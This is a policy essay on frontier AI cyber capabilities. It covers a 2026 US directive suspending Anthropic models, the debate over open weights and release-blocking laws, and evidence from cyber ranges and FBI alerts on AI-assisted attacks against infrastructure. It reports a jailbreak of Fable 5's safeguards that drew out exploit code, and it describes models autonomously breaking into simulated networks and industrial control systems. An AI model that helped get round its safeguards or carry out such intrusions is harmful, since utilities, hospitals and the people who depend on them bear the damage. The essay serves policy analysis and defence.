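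WaterISAC also warned that the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk to hours, so the established practice of installing patches once a month no longer works very well. Small utilities have known for years that they should protect their control systems, but many still haven't. Ordinary practice could stop most attacks if people applied it, but that is a better reason to spend money on water companies' security than to release a dangerous model before they have done the work.

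### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights would resolve most of these complaints about access. A hospital could run the model on its own computers, keep its network plans private and continue using the model regardless of what Anthropic or the US government decided. The Stimson Center adds that people in poorer countries can cheaply adapt open models to local needs, scientists can use them to reproduce one another's work, and many outsiders can look for faults that one company's staff might miss. It also warns that if American companies stop publishing good open models, much of the world will use Chinese ones.

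The institute expects an open model with Mythos's abilities within about a year, and concludes that governments should prepare for it instead of trying to prevent it. They should prepare, but a year could still be valuable to defenders, so eventual access for everyone is not enough reason to publish such a model now.

The most serious objection, which the Stimson Center doesn't discuss, is that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published. This matters more for infrastructure than for fraud, partly because fraud produces thousands of complaints, and banks and email providers can change their checks in response even if the model stays available. The first successful attack on infrastructure may already be a disaster, so the useful warnings are failed attempts. A company that hosts a model may see these in its records and respond with stricter filters, but nobody keeps such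 records for a model that an attacker has downloaded.

A developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights, but recall would prevent less fraud than infrastructure damage, since weaker models can already write convincing scams. Suppose a new model is used for $100 million of fraud a year and causes $100 million a year of expected damage to infrastructure, and that existing open models would allow 90% of the fraud and none of the infrastructure damage. Withdrawing the new model six months before an equivalent appeared would prevent $5 million of fraud and $50 million of infrastructure damage.

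The case for open weights is strong when a model adds little to what people can already download, and weakest for the first model that can harm infrastructure in a new way. A developer could keep that model on its own servers at first and publish the weights once other open models had caught up. Hospitals and small countries would have to wait for the weights, but they would then have a model that nobody else could switch off.

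## The case for giving governments the power to block a release

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it at any time, but nobody makes it do so. Supporters of giving governments the power to block releases don't want the company that profits from a launch to make the final decision. They argue that the company would bear only a small part of the cost of an infrastructure failure, and that it can't see classified information about who is planning attacks.

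### What a developer doesn't pay for or know

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model now instead of in three months, but doing so creates a 1% chance of a blackout that costs $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice what the developer gains. But if lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer at most $10 billion, its own expected loss is at most $100 million, so it can expect to come out at least $400 million ahead. The example leaves out the public's gains from having the model sooner, which a government would also have to count.

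The same gap exists for fraud, since victims rarely learn which model a swindler used. The gap is therefore a reason to regulate developers generally, perhaps through fines or liability. It is a reason to block a release only where paying for the harm afterwards isn't enough, and the clearest case is a blackout that kills people.

The point about secret information applies to infrastructure in particular. A company may know that its model can break into a certain kind of control system without knowing that a foreign intelligence service has already broken into the utilities that use such systems. An agency could warn the company without having any power over the release, but the company would still decide how much the warning mattered.

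Some of the people this power would bind support it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted a regulator like America's Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic had previously backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a stricter law might have missed the real ones, but Mythos Preview persuaded him that the risks had arrived.

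Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release only if the tests showed unacceptable risk in these four areas, and the law would have to protect developers against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

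Fraud is not among the four risks, though a model that automated ransomware attacks would presumably count under cyberattacks. Amodei also acknowledged the old objection that regulators often know too little to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Outside testing is meant to help with that, but it would not supply the secret information about attackers, so the government would still need people who could combine that information with the test results.

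### The June directive

The US government stopped a release that same month, without any such law. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

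On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carries a report by Reuters, which saw the letter. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. The first lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An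 expert Reuters consulted said the department had never used this power. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries.

Anthropic obeyed the directive and objected to it the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the weakness only verbally. It called the weakness narrow and said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that if governments recalled every model with a flaw like this, no frontier developer could release anything. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and had approved it.

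Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also said that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the marginal risk from this weakness was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, had evaluated the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

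Officials might still have had reason to worry. Someone had found a gap in the filters within three days of the launch, and a narrow gap can lead to a wider one. The model behind the filters was at least as strong as Mythos Preview, so a mistake would have been serious. If officials reasoned this way, they never published their reasoning.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick exempted named organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. Bove reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it has more safeguards than Mythos 5, which makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who uses the model.

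The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

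Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Beyond this fix, it promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to help them.

### Infrastructure, misuse or foreign access

The directive was officially about foreign access, but it suited that purpose badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, while the directive covered foreign nationals from every country. The directive did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Its terms would have let an American ransomware gang keep using Fable 5 while barring a security team at a Canadian hospital.

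A weakness in a safeguard against misuse triggered the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

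Infrastructure comes up mainly at the end of the episode. DW reported that, according to Anthropic, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were those that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". But Lutnick's letter of June 26 discussed "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and that term again points to foreign access.

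It seems most plausible that officials feared a foreign service would use the model to find flaws in American software, and that they used export law because it was the quickest tool they had. That fear includes both attacks on infrastructure and spying that causes no damage. The stated grounds do not include ordinary fraud or ransomware.

It is also doubtful whether export law allows this. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the bureau lacked it.

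The department could argue that access amounts to handing over the technology, because foreign laboratories can use it for distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in America as an export. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion, the legal AI company, sued over them, so a court may never decide the question.

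### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), ten days before the directive. It gave agencies 60 days to create secret tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the NSA would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner got them, and the government would help choose those partners.

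For infrastructure, the order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates finding flaws and distributing patches. For ordinary crime, it tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Neither part provides for blocking a model, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

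Early analyses disagreed about how much this mattered. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described it as a sign that the administration had little interest in regulating AI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that the order laid the groundwork for a mandatory system but did not create one.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, showed how the government might use the arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two White House offices had asked for a limited release so that the government could test the model first. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI would start with 20 partners and that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

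OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the limited release on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI had judged the model to be below its Critical level because, in tests on two browsers, the model found flaws and the building blocks of exploits but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. The company agreed to the request as a "short-term step" but objected to making this the normal process, arguing that it would keep the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. On July 8 the administration approved a broad launch.

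Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The government sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets it early, and says when the public may have it. After June 12, every developer knew what might happen if it refused. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) again called this "de facto" licensing and pointed out that the finished framework was still secret, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

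The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. Kessler came close to confirming it when a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

However, a source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before the action against Anthropic, so the directive can't be the only reason it cooperated. A developer that ignores the framework also breaks no law. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt.

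"Licensing" therefore fairly describes the pressure on developers, but not their legal position. OpenAI had to wait for permission without criteria it could read, a date by which to expect an answer or a right of appeal, all of which an applicant for a real licence usually has.

### How much harm each law requires

A law that let the government block a model's release would need a test for when to do so. Existing laws and proposals contain several such tests, and most of them leave out general misuse.

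California's SB-53, the source of the $1 billion benchmark for catastrophe, counts deaths, injuries or damage only if they arise from a single incident. If that incident is a cyberattack or a theft, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. A year of fraud is not a single incident, and fraudsters usually direct their tools themselves, so the definition excludes general misuse by design.

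SB-53's oversight condition may also exclude some infrastructure attacks. If saboteurs used a model to write an exploit and then shut down a power grid themselves, the law's cyberattack category might not apply. In any case, the law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but doesn't let California stop a release.

New York came closer to doing so. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the act's wording close to that of California's law.

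The European Union has a broader test. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists cyber offence among the risks they must assess. This category covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, and includes models that make such attacks much easier for people to carry out. The code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Automated ransomware attacks on thousands of small firms could qualify, but better-written scam emails probably could not. The AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer for refusing.

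Anthropic seems to have narrowed its position over the year. In June Amodei asked for a power to stop "unacceptable risks" and for evaluators authorised by the government. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

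| Test | What has to be at stake | Could general misuse qualify? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Only as one enormous incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Only as one enormous incident | No |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Yes for mass ransomware, probably not for scams | Yes, through the Commission |
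| Export rule used in June | Unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence gets the item | No | Yes, by letter |
| Amodei's June proposal | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Perhaps for ransomware, not for scams | Yes |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | No | Yes, through a court |

A high bar leaves out nearly all the harm that Anterola and colleagues expect from a model like Mythos Preview. Only two of their ten kinds of attack do more than $1 billion of damage per success, and those two account for less than $10 million of the $67.9 billion a year. There is some reason to exclude the rest, since weaker models already allow most of it. But the bar would also exclude the $12 billion a year in harm that Mythos Preview adds compared with GPT-5.5, because no single attack on a large firm comes near $1 billion.

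Whether ordinary crime meets the threshold can depend on how a court counts incidents. If a gang used a model to release a worm that locked the computers of 10,000 firms in a week, causing $200,000 of damage to each, a court would probably count that as one incident with $2 billion of damage. If gangs instead used the same model to break into those firms one at a time, the total damage would be the same, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

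The word "imminent" in the leaked bill sets a further limit. A judge might take it to mean days or weeks. The government would then have to allow the release of a model that could break widely used cryptography if attackers needed a few years to use the result. A judge who also considered how long defenders need to respond might let the government block the release, so a good law would define the word.

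The June directive would very likely have failed this test. Anthropic could have shown the court that Haiku 4.5 wrote the same exploit, and the government would have needed stronger evidence than a verbal description. People who think the directive was a mistake will see this as a reason to support the bill, while those who think a gap in Fable 5's filters justified a precautionary pause will conclude that the bill makes the government wait too long for proof.

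### Secrecy, favouritism and capture

Most critics of the directive accept that a government may sometimes have to stop a model, but object to how this government did it. In an August 3 letter, five senators supported "serious, technically informed action" but called the process opaque and ad hoc (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked what standards the administration uses, which officials decide, and how a company can respond to the evidence or appeal. They also asked how the administration distinguishes an isolated gap in a filter, or a flaw the developer can fix, from an ability that creates unacceptable risk. They wanted Congress to write the answers into law.

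The government has legitimate reasons to keep its evidence secret. If the NSA published its tests, attackers would learn which abilities it fears most, and a warning about a particular foreign unit might expose the source. These reasons don't apply to the rules, which the government has also kept secret. It finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. As a compromise, the senators suggested an unclassified answer with a classified annex. A court can also examine secret evidence in private, so the need for secrecy doesn't rule out an appeal.

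The objection that the decision was arbitrary is stronger. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained that the decision followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the directive and said they didn't need to. The usual defence is that governments must act quickly, since a review that takes a month is useless if attackers need a week. That can justify a quick first order, but not 18 days in which the company had to negotiate in private to get its product back.

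Conner proposes that Congress let the executive restrict a model for a limited time, and require it to disclose the restriction and defend it in court. Congress could also overrule the restriction. If the order lapsed after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it, the government could still act on the day it received a warning, but it would have to show its evidence within those ten days to keep the restriction in place.

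Anthropic has proposed a way to make such decisions less arbitrary, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By the first measure, the weakness in the Amazon report would have scored close to zero. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic would start countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

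Officials might also use the power against companies they dislike, which would be worse than using it clumsily. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Conner imagines a government that secretly names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other's. In this case, the government and Anthropic were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

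Officials also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over similar concerns, which is some evidence that revenge against Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation. They asked OpenAI but ordered Anthropic, and if Politico is right that Amodei had refused requests to withdraw Fable, that could explain the difference. Outsiders can't be sure, which is a good argument for written criteria and a judge.

The James Madison Institute prefers to keep testing voluntary, since CAISI already evaluates new models before release with the developers' consent. This works well with companies that want to cooperate, but the government has no fallback when one refuses. In June, officials stretched export law to fill that gap. If Congress granted a narrow power to block releases, that might leave less room for abuse than leaving a determined commerce secretary to stretch other laws.

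Regulators can also end up serving the companies they regulate. Anthropic drafted a bill about when the government may block AI models, including Anthropic's, and large companies are writing the scale that officials may use to judge jailbreaks of their own models. Amazon, which reported the weakness in Fable 5, is helping to write that scale. Mandatory testing would cost a small competitor proportionally more than it would cost Google, though Amodei's proposal would exempt developers below the computing threshold.

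Governments can't easily avoid regulatory capture, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies. They can reduce it by hiring their own testers and by writing the final standard themselves after hearing from everyone, including the utilities and hospitals that a bad decision would harm. Capture also has limits, since the first models the US government stopped belonged to the company that had lobbied hardest for such a power.

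Foreign customers have a different complaint, which is that they have no say in American decisions that affect them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes Washington as now treating access to American models as a matter of national security, and some European lawmakers called the June order a "kill switch". A national authority will naturally weigh harm to its own infrastructure first, although the same model may also protect or endanger a British water company's pumps.

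The five senators fear that customers who can't rely on American models will turn to Chinese ones. The voluntary framework doesn't cover those Chinese models because it excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Conner would extend the temporary power to open models, but it would be effective only before a developer publishes the weights.

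## How soon AI-assisted attacks could damage infrastructure

Anthropic's leaked bill would let the US government block a model only for an imminent risk, and supporters of withholding a model expect attackers to strike before defenders have finished their repairs. Applying either position requires a way to tell whether a danger is imminent. A new model can lead to a blackout or a contaminated water supply only if four conditions hold at once: the model can do the work the attack requires, a hostile group can get the model, the group wants to cause that damage, and its target is exposed.

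Most of the published evidence concerns what models can do. It is easy to overweight, because capability alone doesn't determine how soon an attack could damage infrastructure. Suppose that over the next year there is a 50% chance that a model can do the work, a 50% chance that a hostile group gets it, a 20% chance that the group wants to do physical damage, and a 50% chance that its target is exposed. If these are independent, the chance of all four is 2.5%. If a test proves that the model can do the work, that chance rises only to 5%. The real figure could be higher, because a group that badly wants to damage a power grid will also try harder to get a model and find a weak target.

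### The first two British test networks

The best-known tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds cyber ranges and lets models attack them. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network. Anterola and colleagues took their 60% success rate from this range. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. It is small and weakly defended, and the testers built an attack route into it. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

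GPT-5.5 did not complete the industrial range, and no other model had at that point, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview then became the first to complete both ranges, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. The last column below shows the true success rates reasonably consistent with each result (the exact 95% interval for that number of attempts).

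| Model | Simulated network | Completed | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Office | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | Office | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| Mythos Preview | Office | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| Mythos Preview | Industrial | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |

Ten attempts are too few to rank GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview confidently. If the two were equally good and had eight successes between them, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six and two about 17% of the time. The difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is much harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

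An attacker can try again after a failure, so a model's exact success rate may matter less to an attacker than to someone comparing models. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. But on a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders, and a model that fails because it lacks a skill will probably fail the same way next time.

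More computing power also helps. AISI allowed each run on the office network up to 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, while Mythos Preview and a cyber version of GPT-5.5 made rapid progress beyond one million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at one million would therefore have underestimated the newest models the most. The results also mean that an attacker can get further by spending more on computing power, without becoming more skilled.

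### Zero Energy and the newest models

By December, those two ranges no longer showed what the best models could do. On December 1, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted route. Despite its name, it simulates a commercial research company, not a power company. The models began on a machine connected to the network, with no passwords for anything on the network. They had to obtain the administrator's password hash for the part of the network that held the research. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that intruders can often use in place of the real one.

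GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in about five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That result makes its plausible success rate 74% or higher. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had launched broadly only two months before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time. Almost any criminal gang could afford a run with either Astra model. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

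How the models succeeded matters at least as much as how often they did. They had only a goal to work from, so they formed theories about how the defended services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. This is some evidence that models can do more than repeat attacks they have read about, and a model that can work out an unfamiliar office system might also work out an unfamiliar control system.

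AISI also gave reasons to interpret the result cautiously. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply ask Astra to do the same. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. The software lacked recent patches, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' stronger defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

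The lack of defenders in the test probably matters most for infrastructure. A large power company would have at least one full shift to notice a 15-hour attack. A small water company with no security staff is closer to the test conditions.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios involving industrial equipment. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, ran the tests in its isolated laboratory. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, the models reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They navigated systems they had not seen before, changed approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment.

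This goes well beyond three successes in ten on Cooling Tower, though the tests aren't directly comparable. The claim that models can't operate industrial equipment is now hard to defend. But causing a disaster is much harder than moving a machine in a laboratory, because a utility also has protections that don't involve computers.

### From an office computer to a broken pump

In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The American security training institute SANS and the power industry's centre for sharing threat information reconstructed the attack a few months later. The hackers had got in by email and stayed inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. They stole employees' passwords, used them to reach the control network, and opened the circuit breakers with the operators' own software. Staff then drove to the substations and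 closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours.

The hackers first had to cross from the office network to the control network. Engineers separate the two through segmentation, connecting them only at a few guarded points or not at all. In practice, companies often leave connections open so that managers can see production figures or a supplier can repair equipment remotely. The hackers in the Ukrainian attack came through a legitimate remote connection. A model that tests every connection would be good at finding one like it, and Booz Allen's 16-minute figure suggests that the crossing may not delay an attack for long.

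An intruder who gets across then faces unfamiliar equipment. A small, rugged computer called a programmable logic controller usually runs a pump, and manufacturers have their own software and message formats for these controllers. Few ordinary hackers know them, which used to be a serious obstacle, but a model that can draw on the manuals makes it less of one. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported in September that Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking controllers that water utilities and other industries use.

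Knowledge of the physical process is harder to get from a manual. An intruder who can change any setting at a water plant and wants to make people ill still has to know which of several hundred settings control the chemicals, how much water the tanks hold, how long it takes to reach customers, and which alarms will sound. If the tanks hold a day's supply, the staff may have hours to notice a bad reading and shut a valve. Much of this knowledge is in the engineers' heads or in drawings of that one plant. A model could find the drawings on a stolen office computer and interpret them quickly, but it couldn't practise on the real plant without risking discovery.

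Stopping a plant takes much less understanding than making it do something dangerous. An intruder who switches off everything within reach will probably cause an outage without knowing how the process works. Assumptions about how well attackers understand the process therefore affect estimates of how bad an attack would be more than estimates of whether one could happen.

Manual operation limits the damage from an attack, and AI does little to weaken this defense. Working by hand saved Ukraine from a much longer blackout. The hackers also wrecked devices that the power companies used to control substations remotely, so staff had to keep working by hand after power returned. But manual operation requires trained staff, and enough of them to reach every site, and companies that automate tend to keep fewer of these workers.

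Attackers can also stop infrastructure without touching its controls. In 2021 ransomware hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. None of the barriers above would have prevented that. Several models can already take over an office network, which is enough to cause this kind of disruption. The ransomware gangs that would use them are more interested in money than in causing damage.

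### Old equipment

Few people understand equipment that has run untouched for 20 years, but its age mostly helps attackers, including those who use the newest AI. Engineers designed many older controllers for closed networks and did not include passwords. These controllers execute any properly formed command that reaches them, so an intruder can operate them without a zero-day.

Old equipment also keeps its known flaws for a long time. Suppose a plant installs patches once a year, and researchers publish a flaw at a random time between patches. If attackers need 60 days to turn the published flaw into a working attack, the plant is exposed for an average of about 127 days. If a model cuts that to one day, the average rises to about 181. With the same change, an office that patches every 30 days goes from no exposure to an average of about 14 days. AI therefore adds more days of exposure at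 the plant than at the office, but most of the plant's exposure comes from its yearly schedule and would exist without AI.

Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects hackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028 (Computer Weekly, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, 2026). In November he partly blamed the technology's owners, saying, "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). If he is right that known flaws are the main danger, attackers may not need a model that discovers new ones.

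POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), which includes advice from the equipment maker Siemens Energy, compares the 15 minutes AI can take to exploit a flaw with the months utilities take to recover. Siemens Energy has services to sell, but its point about slow recovery is credible because a replacement transformer or turbine part can take months to arrive even without an attack.

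### Who has the models, and what they want

The models that did best in these tests are not freely available in the form AISI tested. An attacker would have to get past Astra's filters, pass an identity check, steal the model or use a weaker one. In July, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were about to be released. It did significantly worse than the best models at writing exploits and in the simulated office network, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Another open model, GLM-5.2, got as far through that network as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier.

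Attackers can automate their work before those models catch up. ARTEX is open-source software that uses a language model to run a break-in from the first look at a target to the theft of its data. Its original developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October after reports that criminals were using it, but copies and a commercial version remain. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, according to an FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Some of its users have very little technical skill.

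AI changes attackers' motives less than it changes the other conditions for an attack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The agency also thinks China is probably the best equipped to carry out an AI-powered attack on British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). A government with that ability has strong reasons not to use it in peacetime, because the victim may retaliate. In 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently in preparation for a conflict. The timing of an attack by such a state therefore depends more on political crises than on model releases.

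Terrorists and some hacktivists have fewer reasons to hold back, but until now they have usually lacked the skill. A better model could make an attack happen sooner by giving that skill to people who already have the motive. Ransomware gangs fall somewhere in between. They may avoid causing a blackout because of the attention it would bring, but they have a reason to attack hospitals, since a hospital that can't treat patients is under great pressure to pay.

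### What the warnings report

An official warning that hackers are attacking infrastructure can mean any of three things, and news reports often call all three "attacks." Hackers target a power company when they scan its website or try stolen passwords. They intrude when they get into its computers, and they cause physical disruption when they stop the electricity or break equipment. Computer Weekly reported 200 attacks by hostile states in five months, or about 40 a month. Most of them can't have caused physical disruption, or Britain would have had constant outages.

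In June the Five Eyes agencies warned that within months AI models would be able to launch major attacks and overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). Astra's results on Zero Energy support the warning about capability. Three months later, however, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). General attacks then rose sharply in the autumn. The delay suggests that attackers, like defenders, need time to put a new tool to use.

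The NCSC's November warning gave a longer period of two years, but news outlets reported it differently. The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters story, wrote that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its infrastructure in that time. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) called such attacks likely by 2028. This is a stronger claim, because "likely" means a chance of more than 50%, and a country can sensibly prepare for something that has a 10% chance of happening. Neither outlet reported that an attack would succeed.

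The FBI's warnings are more useful because they describe attacks that have already happened. Its November alert listed energy and healthcare among the industries that ARTEX users had targeted since August. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The alert described in most detail the harm to South Korean financial institutions, which lost personal information on about 67,000 people. Attackers also compromised a backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

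On December 5 the FBI extended this to AI tools in general. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), it reported campaigns since at least October against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement". (American agencies now call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.) That phrase about sectors covers a police department's email as well as a power station. The FBI listed techniques for breaking into office and cloud systems: finding login pages, guessing passwords on a large scale, and collecting details of a company's personnel software. The stages it described run from reconnaissance to data theft.

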